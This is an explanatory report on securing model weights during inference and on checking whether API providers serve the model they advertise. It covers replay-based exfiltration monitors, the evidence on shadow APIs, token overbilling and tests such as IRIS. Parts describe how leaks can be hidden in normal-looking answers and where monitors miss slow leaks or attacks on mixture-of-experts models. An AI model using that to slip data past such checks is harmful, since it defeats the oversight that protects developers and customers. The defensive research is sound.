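### What high security costs

Having to keep the software fixed may be one of the largest drawbacks of securing these servers. If every change to batching or caching needs testing and a signature before it can run near the weights, improvements arrive later and each token costs more in the meantime. Research also slows down because staff can't experiment directly on the machines that hold the model.

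Strict secrecy also makes it harder to hire people and work together. Thiergart argued that dividing up information as US intelligence programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, that government clearances take too long, and that few engineers would move to a remote site to be near the servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a laboratory trying to hide its techniques from the most capable states would face similar burdens, including limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of those measures could take years to prepare and require government support.

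There are few dollar estimates of what this protection costs. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, notes that building security features into a new data centre costs less than adding them later. It also predicts that companies will spend too little, because they don't bear the harm a theft does to national security and other companies. A developer that slowed its service to protect the weights would bear the full expense itself and could lose customers to less careful rivals.

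### Limiting the data that leaves

Developers can get some of the benefit of isolation on ordinary servers by limiting outgoing data, which restricts theft even if nobody notices the intruder. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network.

Days to copy the weights = size of weights ÷ (daily outgoing data × share that can carry stolen data)

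Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and its service sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. An intruder who could use all of that traffic would need one day to steal the weights. If checks on the answers limited hidden data to 0.5% of the traffic, the intruder could take only 5 gigabytes a day and would need 200 days. By then, free open-weight models would probably have caught up with the stolen one.

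At about four bytes per token, a thousand gigabytes of text is 250 billion tokens, about 50% more than DeepSeek's entire service generated each day in early 2025. A small service can set a far lower limit. The hospital's 1,000 daily summaries take up about half a megabyte. If the server that wrote them could send out only 1 megabyte a day, copying a thousand gigabytes would take more than 2,700 years.

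The limit has to cover all the servers together. The eight-GPU server in the earlier theft example generates at most about 370 million tokens a day, or 1.5 gigabytes of text, so stealing the whole model through it would take almost two years. If an intruder controlled 100 such servers and sent a different hundredth of the weights through each, the theft would take a week.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that thieves can compress the weights before sending them, so estimates of the transfer time based on the full file size are too long.

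Defenders can use compression too. Ordinary language compresses much more than weights usually do, so a developer can compress the answers and set a tighter limit on outgoing data without cutting customers off. The developer can also delete a model's hidden reasoning before the answer leaves the protected area, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a stricter arrangement for the most capable models. A weaker model outside the protected area writes the customer's answer and sends short questions to the stronger model inside. If the stronger model can reply only yes or no, ten replies carry ten bits of information, whereas a 120-token summary contains about 3,800 bits before compression. Quality may fall because the customer doesn't get the stronger model's full answer.

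### Checking answers by replay

To reduce the share of traffic that can carry hidden data, a developer needs to detect altered answers. Replay checks for them by comparing an answer with what the model should have written. Looking for strange text isn't enough, because a compromised server could hide data in answers that read normally.

A model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server uses a random number to choose one. Suppose that after "Take one tablet", the model gives "daily" a probability of 60% and "twice" 40%. The server writes "daily" if the random number is below 0.6 and "twice" otherwise. The random numbers come from a formula that starts with a value called a seed. A second server with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed should therefore choose the same tokens.

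*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that records each prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server picks a random sample of the records, recalculates the tokens and compares them with what the customer received. If the differences are too large, the security team investigates. The same check can reveal software faults, and a customer can use a version of it to detect heavy quantisation.

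Checking an answer takes less server time than writing it. The trusted server already has the full text, so it can process the prompt and answer together in one prefill pass. For one of the hospital's letters, it makes one pass over about 920 tokens instead of a prefill pass and 120 decode steps. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that for short texts the hardware does three to five times as much work per second this way.

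The trusted server can check a random sample of messages instead of all of them. At two kilobytes per message, 1,000 gigabytes a day is 500 million messages. If 1% of them carried stolen data, a sample of 100,000, or 0.02% of the traffic, would include about 1,000 of those messages.

The comparison has to allow for small numerical differences. Computers round their results, and a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The second server might give "daily" a probability of 60.01% instead of 60%. That difference changes the chosen token only if the random number falls between 0.6 and 0.6001. In the tests by Rinberg and colleagues, rounding could have changed the choice for about 2% of tokens. Their rule therefore accepts any token that rounding could plausibly have produced and flags the others.

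They tested the rule on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could hide data in less than 0.5% of the capacity of accepted answers, while the rule wrongly flagged about 0.01% of honest tokens. This limit is why the time in the example above rises from one day to 200. The 0.5% is a calculated upper limit, so it doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's method.

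Replay depends on the rest of the system being secure. The attacker must not control the checking server or the records, or be able to predict which answers the server will check. Replay also doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a drive.

The system also has to keep prompts and answers at least until it has checked them, which complicates a promise of zero retention. A provider that makes the hospital this promise would have to immediately choose its sample of letters, check them within the protected system and then delete them.

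### Combining weak evidence

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token is too high if a single bad token sets off an alarm. At that rate, 250 honest answers of 300 tokens each (75,000 tokens in total) would produce seven or eight false alarms.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, applied Rinberg and colleagues' rule to four models and ran into this problem. They set an alarm to go off at the first token that the rule placed in its most serious category. It went off in 98% to 100% of honest runs, each of 250 answers, and never detected the simpler of the two attacks they tried. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine the evidence from many tokens, so a less sensitive alarm might have produced better results. Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of both papers.

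The newer method combines evidence from whole answers. Simply asking whether an answer contains a mismatch doesn't help much, because 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one. The method also considers how clear the expected choice was. If two tokens were almost tied, rounding can easily explain a mismatch, but if one was far ahead, a mismatch is more suspicious. The researchers first measure how often each kind of mismatch occurs in honest answers, then keep a running score that starts at 1:

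New score = old score × (1 + stake × (event − honest rate))

The event is 1 if the latest answer contains that kind of mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The stake, which the method sets from earlier answers, controls how strongly each new answer changes the score. Suppose the mismatch appears in 10% of honest answers and the stake is 5. An answer with the mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and one without it halves the score. On honest traffic these cancel out on average:

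0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

Four suspicious answers in a row would raise the score from 1 to 915, well above the alarm threshold of 200. Because the score doesn't tend to grow on honest traffic, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The researchers allow another 1 in 200 for errors in the measured honest rate, which brings the total risk of a false alarm to 1%. The full method averages seven of these scores, each for a different kind of mismatch.

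The table shows the results for a simpler attack and for an attack by someone who knows the seed. The last column gives the share of runs in which the method raised an alarm within 250 answers, at the fastest leak tested.

| Model | Simpler attack: median answers before alarm | Better-informed attack: runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 1.7% |
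| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% |

The method caught the simpler attack in every run and raised no false alarms on honest traffic. Its failures were with the two mixture-of-experts models, whose honest answers contain more mismatches, which can hide an attack. Four models are too few to show that this design caused the failures, but the results are a concern because most of the largest open-weight models use it. When the leak was slower, the method also missed some attacks on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-32B.

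A missed leak could still be too slow to steal a large model. The undetected leaks carried less than 0.05 bits per token. At that rate, an attacker who controlled the whole service in the example, with its 250 billion tokens a day, would need about 21 months to copy a terabyte. But a slow leak could quickly expose something as small as an encryption key or a patient's letter. The developer also has to remeasure the honest rate whenever it changes the serving software or customers start sending different kinds of prompts.

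### Keeping weights unreadable to the machine's owner

An administrator, or an intruder with the same powers, could also read the weights from a server's memory. Encrypting the file on disk doesn't prevent this, because the server has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing addresses this danger by restricting where the weights can be decrypted.

The server's main processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts that area's memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that a GPU extends this protection by keeping part of its own memory behind a hardware barrier that the operating system and the cloud company's administrators can't cross. The weights travel encrypted from the processor to the GPU, and the system decrypts them only behind that barrier.

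The developer needs to know that the barrier is in place before it sends the decryption key. It checks this through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running. As the server starts, it calculates a digital fingerprint of each important piece of software. The hardware signs the fingerprints with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer's key service checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with those of approved software, and sends the decryption key only if they match. Nvidia describes the same sequence for its own system. If an intruder changed the software to copy the weights, the fingerprint would change and the server wouldn't receive the key.

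A valid attestation shows the developer that a genuine chip started with approved software. When a cloud company runs the model, the developer can therefore send the weights without trusting every administrator there. Attestation doesn't show that the approved software is free of flaws, so the white paper on confidential inference by Anthropic and the security company Irregular treats the environment in which engineers build the software as part of the system to protect. Irregular's announcement of the paper calls confidential computing one "part of a security system" for weights.

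Attestation can show a customer which software will process a prompt. Before sending a letter, the hospital's computer could check the statement and refuse any server not running a version that keeps no logs. If the fingerprints also cover the weights, the hospital can confirm which file the server loaded. But a fingerprint doesn't show what the software does. To learn that, the hospital needs published code or an auditor it trusts, and developers of closed models seldom publish their code.

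The protection slows the server down slightly. In tests of Nvidia's H100 published by Zhu and colleagues in 2024, the protection added less than 7% to the time for most typical requests and almost nothing for large models or long texts. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data between the processor and the GPU. The price may rise by a larger percentage. Creative Strategies' *Confidential AI* estimates that confidential machines cost 20% to 30% more in regulated industries, or $800 to $1,200 a month extra for the hospital's two H100s. The consultancy calls this a working estimate and hasn't yet checked it against price lists.

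Physical attacks are a more serious weakness. In 2025 several groups of academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment could defeat the protections in Intel and AMD processors. In some cases they extracted secret keys that would let an attacker forge attestations. A developer could then accept a forged attestation from a machine that offered no protection and send that machine the key to the weights.

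Chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs also depends on the main processor's trusted execution environment, so breaking into the processor could also expose the GPU. The researchers want future AI chips to control access to their own memory and detect tampering, but manufacturers need years to develop such features. Until then, confidential computing works best in a building with good physical security.

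### Why every extra host adds risk

Developers sell through several cloud companies because customers want to buy from the one they already use and because computing power is scarce. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter by elsiejang1, reports that in November 2025 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to work with all three of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that its models run on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Each type of chip has its own security design, so the developer has to check each one separately, while an attacker needs to find a weakness in only one.

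If every host has the same independent chance of losing the weights in a year, the combined risk is:

Chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − chance per host)^number of hosts

If each host had, for illustration, a 1% chance of having the weights stolen, the combined risk would be 3% with three hosts and 9.6% with ten. One poorly secured host can add more risk than all the others together. If two hosts have a 1% chance and a third has 10%, the combined risk is 11.8%. IAPS warns that limits on energy and permits in the West will lead developers to build many data centres in other regions, where it considers them especially vulnerable.

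By RAND's count, a model that was then among the world's best has leaked beyond recall at least once, and perhaps twice. In both cases, the weights had already left the developer's own machines. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online after the company had given the weights to approved researchers. In early 2024 Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a Mistral model.

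Extra hosts also make it harder to check the traffic for hidden data. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the developer can't see customers' prompts and answers, so it can't replay them for this check. AWS would have to run the check itself or give a trusted server access to the records. This separation keeps the hospital's letters away from the developer, but it also means the developer depends on AWS to notice a compromised server.

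## Why would a provider serve a different model from the one it sells, and does it happen?

A provider charges for the model named on the bill, but its costs depend on the model it actually runs. Because the customer sees only the text, the provider can raise its profit by running a cheaper model. Researchers have found signs of this among unofficial resellers. When established hosts and developers have delivered worse answers, the known causes have mostly been engineering mistakes or cuts they announced.

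### What a provider gains

Gain per token = share of requests substituted × (cost of advertised model − cost of substitute)

The table applies this to two sellers. One is a host that runs Llama 3 70B on its own GPUs at the costs Erdil estimated. The other is a reseller that buys answers at the official prices *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded in December 2025.

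| Substitution | Cost of advertised model | Cost of substitute | Share of requests | Gain per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host uses 4-bit weights instead of 8-bit | $0.37 | $0.23 | 100% | $0.14 |
| Host uses 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit | $0.70 | $0.23 | 100% | $0.47 |
| Reseller uses DeepSeek-Chat instead of GPT-5 | $10.00 | $0.42 | 100% | $9.58 |
| The same, for one request in five | $10.00 | $0.42 | 20% | $1.92 |

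Saving a few cents per million tokens matters to a host with a thin margin. If it charges $0.60 per million tokens for the eight-bit version, it keeps $0.23 after serving costs. Secretly switching to four-bit weights raises that to $0.37, an increase of 61%.

A reseller can gain far more per token by substituting a cheaper model. One service sold GPT-5 output for $7.14 per million tokens, 29% below OpenAI's price of $10. A reseller that bought every token at OpenAI's price would lose $2.86 per million, and would have to answer about 30% of its traffic with DeepSeek-Chat to break even. But some resellers pay less than the official price, for example by using stolen API keys, so a low price alone doesn't prove substitution.

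### What a provider risks

A large developer has much more to lose. Suppose it spends 20% of its revenue on serving customers and secretly cuts that cost by a tenth, gaining 2% of revenue. If discovery drove away a tenth of its customers for a year, it would lose 10% of revenue but save 2% in serving costs, a net loss of 8%. A year of cheating would be profitable only if the chance of discovery were below 25%. Many engineers would have to know about the change, and any of them could reveal it.

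An anonymous reseller can close and reopen under another name. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 shadow APIs, 15 of them run by individuals without a transparent identity. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing, for unknown reasons.

### Ways to deliver less

Replacing the model with a smaller or older one usually saves the most, but the answers to hard questions may reveal the swap. Undisclosed quantisation saves less and is harder to notice. Low precision isn't dishonest in itself. For example, Moonshot releases the weights of Kimi K2.6 in a four-bit format, so a host that serves them at four bits delivers what the developer published.

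A provider can also drop part of a long prompt and still bill for all of it. If the dropped part of a hospital letter listed an allergy, the model's summary of the letter would omit the allergy and still read well.

Shortening a model's reasoning saves decode steps. A provider that bills honestly by the token gains little from this, because it also loses the revenue from the missing tokens. A provider that charges a flat monthly subscription keeps the whole saving.

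Finally, a provider can run the right model and overstate the number of tokens. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, combine overcounting and substitution in one formula. Leaving out charges for tools, it comes to:

Profit = tokens billed × price of advertised model − tokens generated × cost of the model that ran

If the host that charges $0.60 for eight-bit weights switches to four-bit weights and bills for 10% more tokens than it generates, its profit on a million tokens rises from $0.23 to $0.43.

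### Billing for tokens the customer can't count

A provider can easily overcount reasoning tokens when the customer can't see them. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens and 326 answer tokens, so the customer could see only 11% of the billed output. Sun and colleagues tested four OpenAI models and found that the average ratio of reasoning to answer tokens ranged from 25 to 46.

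A dishonest provider could report more hidden tokens than the model used. It could also pad the reasoning with repeated steps or irrelevant text so that its records matched the bill, as *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes. If the hospital's model used 500 hidden tokens per letter, reporting 600 would add about $152 to the hospital's monthly bill at Fable 5.1's prices. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that proposed audits of hidden tokens can fail when the provider supplies the evidence.

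Even when customers can see the text, they can't be sure how many tokens the model generated, because the same word can be split into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus". A model might generate it as "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider reports "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charges for four tokens instead of two.

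Competition can make overreporting tokens more tempting. Suppose an honest host charges $0.60 per million tokens. A rival could advertise $0.48 and report 1,250 tokens for every 1,000 it generated. It would earn as much from each answer as the honest host while appearing 20% cheaper.

If providers published the probability of each token, customers could reject a split that the model would almost never produce. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest believable split is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But a cheating provider doesn't need the longest one, and the researchers wrote a program that splits some tokens further, checks whether the result is believable and reports the true tokens if it isn't.

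Researchers tested this method of overcharging on answers to 600 chatbot prompts, with the models set to choose tokens more randomly than usual. The amount a provider could overcharge depended on how many unlikely tokens the model could choose from. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, the overcharge was up to 11.2% when the model could choose from the most likely tokens that together had 99% of the probability. With a 90% limit, it fell to 0.28%. The extra revenue could exceed the cost of the check.

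Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead of by the token. If a token averages four characters, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. They prove that, among schemes that add up a price for each token, only those that put a price on each character remove the incentive to misreport how the text was split into tokens. Charging by the character would make the provider's margin vary between answers, because some text needs more tokens per character. It also wouldn't stop a provider from inventing hidden reasoning or making answers longer than necessary.

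These experiments simulate dishonest providers. They show that overcounting could be profitable, but not that any real company has done it.

### Shadow APIs

The best evidence of substitution comes from an audit by Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at CISPA, a German information security research centre. They started with 92 research projects that used language-model APIs in their published code, all from two 2024 conferences, and found that 21 used a shadow API. They then traced the web addresses in that code to other projects and found 17 such services, used in 187 papers.

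They then tested three of the services, labelled A, E and H, between September and December 2025. The three were popular and sold all eight models in the test, which gave 24 combinations of service and model. The results don't cover the other 14 services.

To identify each model, the researchers used fingerprinting, which meant sending the model a set of chosen questions and comparing its answers with those of 60 known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model.

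| Service | Cases that failed the identity check | Examples (advertised model → closest match) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 8 | GPT-5 → GLM-4-9B; DeepSeek-Reasoner → DeepSeek-Chat |
| E | 2 of 8 | GPT-5 → GLM-4-9B; Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| H | 4 of 8 | GPT-4o-mini → Qwen2.5-7B; GPT-5-mini → GPT-5 |

Chance errors can't easily explain 11 failures. When the researchers tested the method on models they controlled, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest ones. At that rate, 24 cases would produce about one false alarm.

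In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered. For example, services A and E advertised Gemini 2.0 Flash, which officially costs $0.40 per million output tokens, but the closest match was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs $2.50. Careless routing or a fingerprinting error is a better explanation for these four than cost-cutting. The other seven matched smaller or older models, or a version without reasoning.

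The GPT-5 results are also puzzling. GLM-4-9B has only 9 billion weights, yet services A and E scored 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics test. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, solved 3% of the problems. The fingerprinting method can only match a service to one of its 60 reference models, so the services may have used a stronger model that wasn't among them.

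A test can miss a substitution if both models score similarly on it. Qwen2.5-7B scored less than two points below the official GPT-4o-mini on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, but 11 points below it on AIME. A customer who checked service H with only GPQA might not have noticed the substitution.

The largest gap in the audit came from a model that passed the identity check. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of MedQA's medical exam questions correctly, while the version sold by each of the three services answered about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services used the real model but switched off or reduced its reasoning. That may not fully explain the drop, because DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 73% on the same test. The three services scored almost the same, so they may have shared a supplier or a fault.

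Paying more did not guarantee getting the advertised model. Service H belongs to a registered company and charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers most closely matched those of Qwen2.5-7B. Across the 24 cases, Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between price and the loss of accuracy, though a modest link could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

Service E lists offers from more than 54 suppliers and labels some of them as distilled or degraded. The researchers bought only offers labelled as official, so openly sold cheap versions can't explain the failures at service E.

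### Independent hosts of open-weight models

Moonshot AI tests how well other companies run its models. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API. The test focuses on tool calls, which are structured requests from a model to another program, for example to look up a patient's medicines.

The first measure is whether the host's model calls a tool in the same situations as Moonshot's:

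Similarity = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's API also makes, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also makes. Because the model's choices are partly random, Moonshot's own API averages only 84% when retested on K2 0905, one version of the model. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 80% for that version and above 73% for K2 Thinking, the reasoning version. In November 2025, 10 of the 12 outside hosts passed for K2 0905, and 9 of 11 passed for K2 Thinking.

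The second measure is the share of tool calls that follow the required format. The table shows the scores for selected hosts and for vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for running models.

| Host or software | Valid tool calls, K2 0905 | Valid tool calls, K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
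| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |
| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |

These gaps matter to customers. If each call succeeds independently and the software doesn't retry, a task that needs five valid calls in a row succeeds about half the time when 87% of calls are valid and about a fifth of the time when 72% are.

The pattern looks more like engineering trouble than cheating. DeepInfra scored perfectly on one model and much lower on the other. AtlasCloud's scores were almost the same as SGLang's on both, which suggests it used similar software without adding its own checks. Moonshot competes with these hosts and treats its own API as the standard, so it has an interest in the results. But it publishes the test program and half the test requests, so a host can check its own score.

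In 2026 Moonshot replaced this test with a broader one, described in its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The new test's six parts include long mathematics problems, which can expose damage from quantisation that short questions miss. Moonshot found widespread gaps between its own API and outside hosts. It traced many complaints about K2 Thinking to wrong settings for choosing tokens, and its API now enforces the right ones.

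### How a faulty template can look like cheating

A provider commits fraud if it knowingly delivers something other than what it advertised and hides the difference. A host that labels a version as four-bit is cutting costs openly, and one that misconfigures its software has made an honest mistake, though the customer may get the same bad answer in each case.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test in which the genuine weights of K2 0905, run with vLLM, completed 218 tool calls, while Moonshot's API completed almost 1,300. A customer who saw only those numbers could reasonably have suspected that the vLLM server was running a much weaker model.

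The main fault was in the chat template, which turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The template should end with a marker that signals the model's turn to answer. A security rule in vLLM discarded the setting that added this marker, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.

There were two smaller faults. vLLM converted empty earlier messages into lists, and the template inserted the lists' code into the prompt. vLLM also discarded some usable tool calls because their labels differed slightly from the expected format.

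Moonshot corrected the template, and the number of successful calls rose from 218 to 971 with the same weights. Most of the remaining failures occurred when the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with a separate program called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked. Several hosts scored about as well on K2 0905 as the repaired vLLM, so the lack of such a check could explain their results even if they served the model they advertised.

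### Developers' own services

Developers also make mistakes with their own models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long prompts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers while using Anthropic's programming tool.

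Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the single most probable one. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact but slightly less efficient calculation.

Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't confirm this, but the details are consistent with an honest mistake. The misrouting had no obvious financial benefit, and customers could easily notice the stray characters. The faults still took weeks to find because Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

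A second episode, in spring 2026, included a deliberate change. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March because some users were waiting too long for answers. Less reasoning also reduces the cost of serving subscribers, but this wasn't substitution, because Anthropic announced the change in the product and let users switch back. It restored the higher default on 7 April after complaints.

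Two other changes also reduced quality. A bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made the model forgetful. Then Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the score on one test by 3%. The company withdrew the instruction after four days, and it also reset subscribers' usage limits. Businesses that called Claude directly through the API didn't have these problems.

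### What contracts and consumer law require

A provider that sells GPT-5 and delivers another model normally breaks its contract, even by accident, because it promised that model by name. Quantisation is less clearly a breach. If a host advertises Llama 3 70B without stating the precision, a customer may struggle to show that four-bit weights break any promise. The hospital could ask for a contract that names the model version, precision and context length, and requires the provider to give notice of changes and access to billing records.

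Consumer law also prohibits misleading claims. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a deceptive claim without proving intent to deceive. Zhang and colleagues compare false model names to the unsupported claims about AI that the commission targeted in 2024. European Union law requires digital services sold to consumers to match their description, but that rule protects private individuals, so a hospital would usually have to rely on its contract.

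Customers of shadow APIs have little practical protection. OpenAI's terms forbid reselling API keys, so a reseller may lose its access without warning. Most of the 17 services published no terms of service, and a customer can't easily sue an unidentified operator who has closed the website.

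## How can a customer check which model answered?

A customer can check which model answered by studying the answers, without the provider's help, but these tests often miss small or partial substitutions. More reliable checks need extra evidence from the provider. The strongest evidence is a cryptographic proof, which takes dozens of times as much computing as producing the answer.

### Asking the model, and setting it exams

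The simplest check is to ask the model its name. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed that a provider can easily defeat this check. They gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a system prompt, an instruction placed before the customer's text, saying they were Meta's LLaMA. The models usually identified themselves as LLaMA. Even without this instruction, they gave only their family name and developer. When asked about their size or precision, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time.

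A customer can also give the model standard exam questions and compare its score with the published one. This works if the substitute is much weaker. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 70B scored 88% and the 8-billion-weight version scored 65%. But an eight-bit version of the 70-billion-weight model scored 87%, and on the science test GPQA it scored 33%, compared with 30% for the original. A provider can also recognise public exam questions and send only those to the real model.

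Another approach is to train a program to recognise each model's writing style. In earlier research, such programs were about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart and about 80% accurate with larger and smaller models from one family. When Cai and colleagues used such programs to distinguish four models from their eight-bit versions, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

### Comparing many answers with a trusted copy

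One answer is weak evidence because models choose tokens partly at random. The hospital could send the same letter to an honest host twice and get two different summaries. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares two large sets of answers, one from the provider and one from a copy of the model that the customer trusts.

Suppose the hospital wants to test a host that sells Gemma 4 31B. It sends 25 prompts to the host ten times each, and gives the same prompts to its own copy with the same settings. It cuts every answer to 50 tokens. For each pair of answers to a prompt, it counts the positions where both have the same token, then calculates:

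Difference = average matches within the host's answers + average matches within the trusted answers − 2 × average matches between the two sets

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the difference close to zero. Suppose answers match at 12 positions on average within each set, but at only 9 between sets. The difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

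To find out whether chance could explain a difference of 6, the hospital randomly divides all the answers into two new sets and repeats the calculation. It does this 1,000 times. If only 8 of these random splits give a difference of 6 or more, chance would produce such a result about 0.8% of the time. That is below the usual limit of 5%, so the hospital would conclude that the host's answers differ from those of its own copy. With that limit, one honest host in twenty would fail by chance.

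Cai and colleagues tried this test on hosts that secretly use eight-bit weights. For smaller models, it detected the change less than 20% of the time, even when the host used the eight-bit version for every request. It worked better for 70-billion-weight models, but if the host substituted only one answer in five, the test did no better than chance. The test can also wrongly flag honest hosts, because different software running the same weights can produce noticeably different answers.

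### Log probabilities

Some APIs return log probabilities along with the text. A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token, so a token with a probability of 50% has a log probability of −0.69. These numbers depend closely on the model's weights, so a customer with a trusted copy of the model can calculate them for the same text and look for differences. This reveals more than comparing the chosen words alone.

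Rounding noise, which also complicates replay, makes log probabilities hard to compare. Cai and colleagues ran the same model on two types of GPU and with different software, and the log probabilities of the first few tokens varied even in these controlled conditions. A commercial host adds more noise because its batches change constantly. An early version of Cai and colleagues' paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, called log probabilities the strongest software method, though not accurate enough. The version presented at the NeurIPS conference concluded that noise in live services makes the method fail.

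A provider can also withhold log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, while Anthropic's returned none.

### IRIS: asking for random numbers

Two methods published in 2026 need only the model's text output and can detect a provider that swaps in another model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, July 2026) introduced one of them, IRIS. It works by prompting a model for short random strings, such as 16 coin tosses written as zeros and ones. Language models are bad at producing random strings, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain opening digits. IRIS learns these biases from known models, then counts how many of the provider's strings look untypical of the advertised model.

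IRIS also estimates how many queries a customer needs:

Queries needed = ln(1 ÷ d) ÷ (substituted share × detection rate per query)

Here d is the chance of missing the substitution that the customer will accept. The detection rate is the share of the substitute's strings that look untypical. It was 0.42 when a four-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, stood in for the sixteen-bit version. If a host substitutes 10% of requests, each query has a 4.2% chance of exposing it. For d = 0.05:

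ln(20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.42) = 3.00 ÷ 0.042 ≈ 71.3, so 72 queries

If the provider substituted another model for 1% of answers, the customer would need 714 queries to detect it. This substitution is easier to detect with larger models. For the four-bit version of a model with 4 billion weights, the detection rate was 1.00, which reduces the number of queries needed from 72 to 30.

The formula limits missed substitutions but not false alarms. It assumes the customer raises the alarm at the first untypical string, and honest models produce some of those too. If 5% of an honest host's strings looked untypical, 72 queries would include at least one about 97% of the time. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, the customer would need to define "untypical" so strictly that fewer than 0.07% of honest strings qualify. Confirming a rate that low takes more than 4,000 strings from the trusted copy.

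For tests on 17 commercial and open models, Zhang, Zhang and Qin therefore used a different rule. The customer sends 80 queries and raises the alarm only if clearly more untypical strings come back than an honest host would produce. To imitate a cheating gateway, they mixed real answers from pairs of models.

| Share of requests substituted | Tests that raised the alarm |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
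| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

These averages cover the 218 pairs, out of 272, that differed enough for the test to work. The other 54 included closely related models, such as different sizes of Qwen3. In one trial, IRIS never detected that GPT-4o-mini was writing 30% of the answers sold as Claude 3.5 Haiku. The false alarm rate averaged 2% but reached 56% for one pair.

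IRIS can raise an alarm even when a host hasn't substituted another model. When the researchers bought the same open-weight models from several hosts, IRIS told the hosts apart in 14 of 15 comparisons. The differences were real, but a customer couldn't tell from the alarm whether a host had used fewer bits than it advertised or just different software. A change in reasoning effort set off the alarm 61% of the time.

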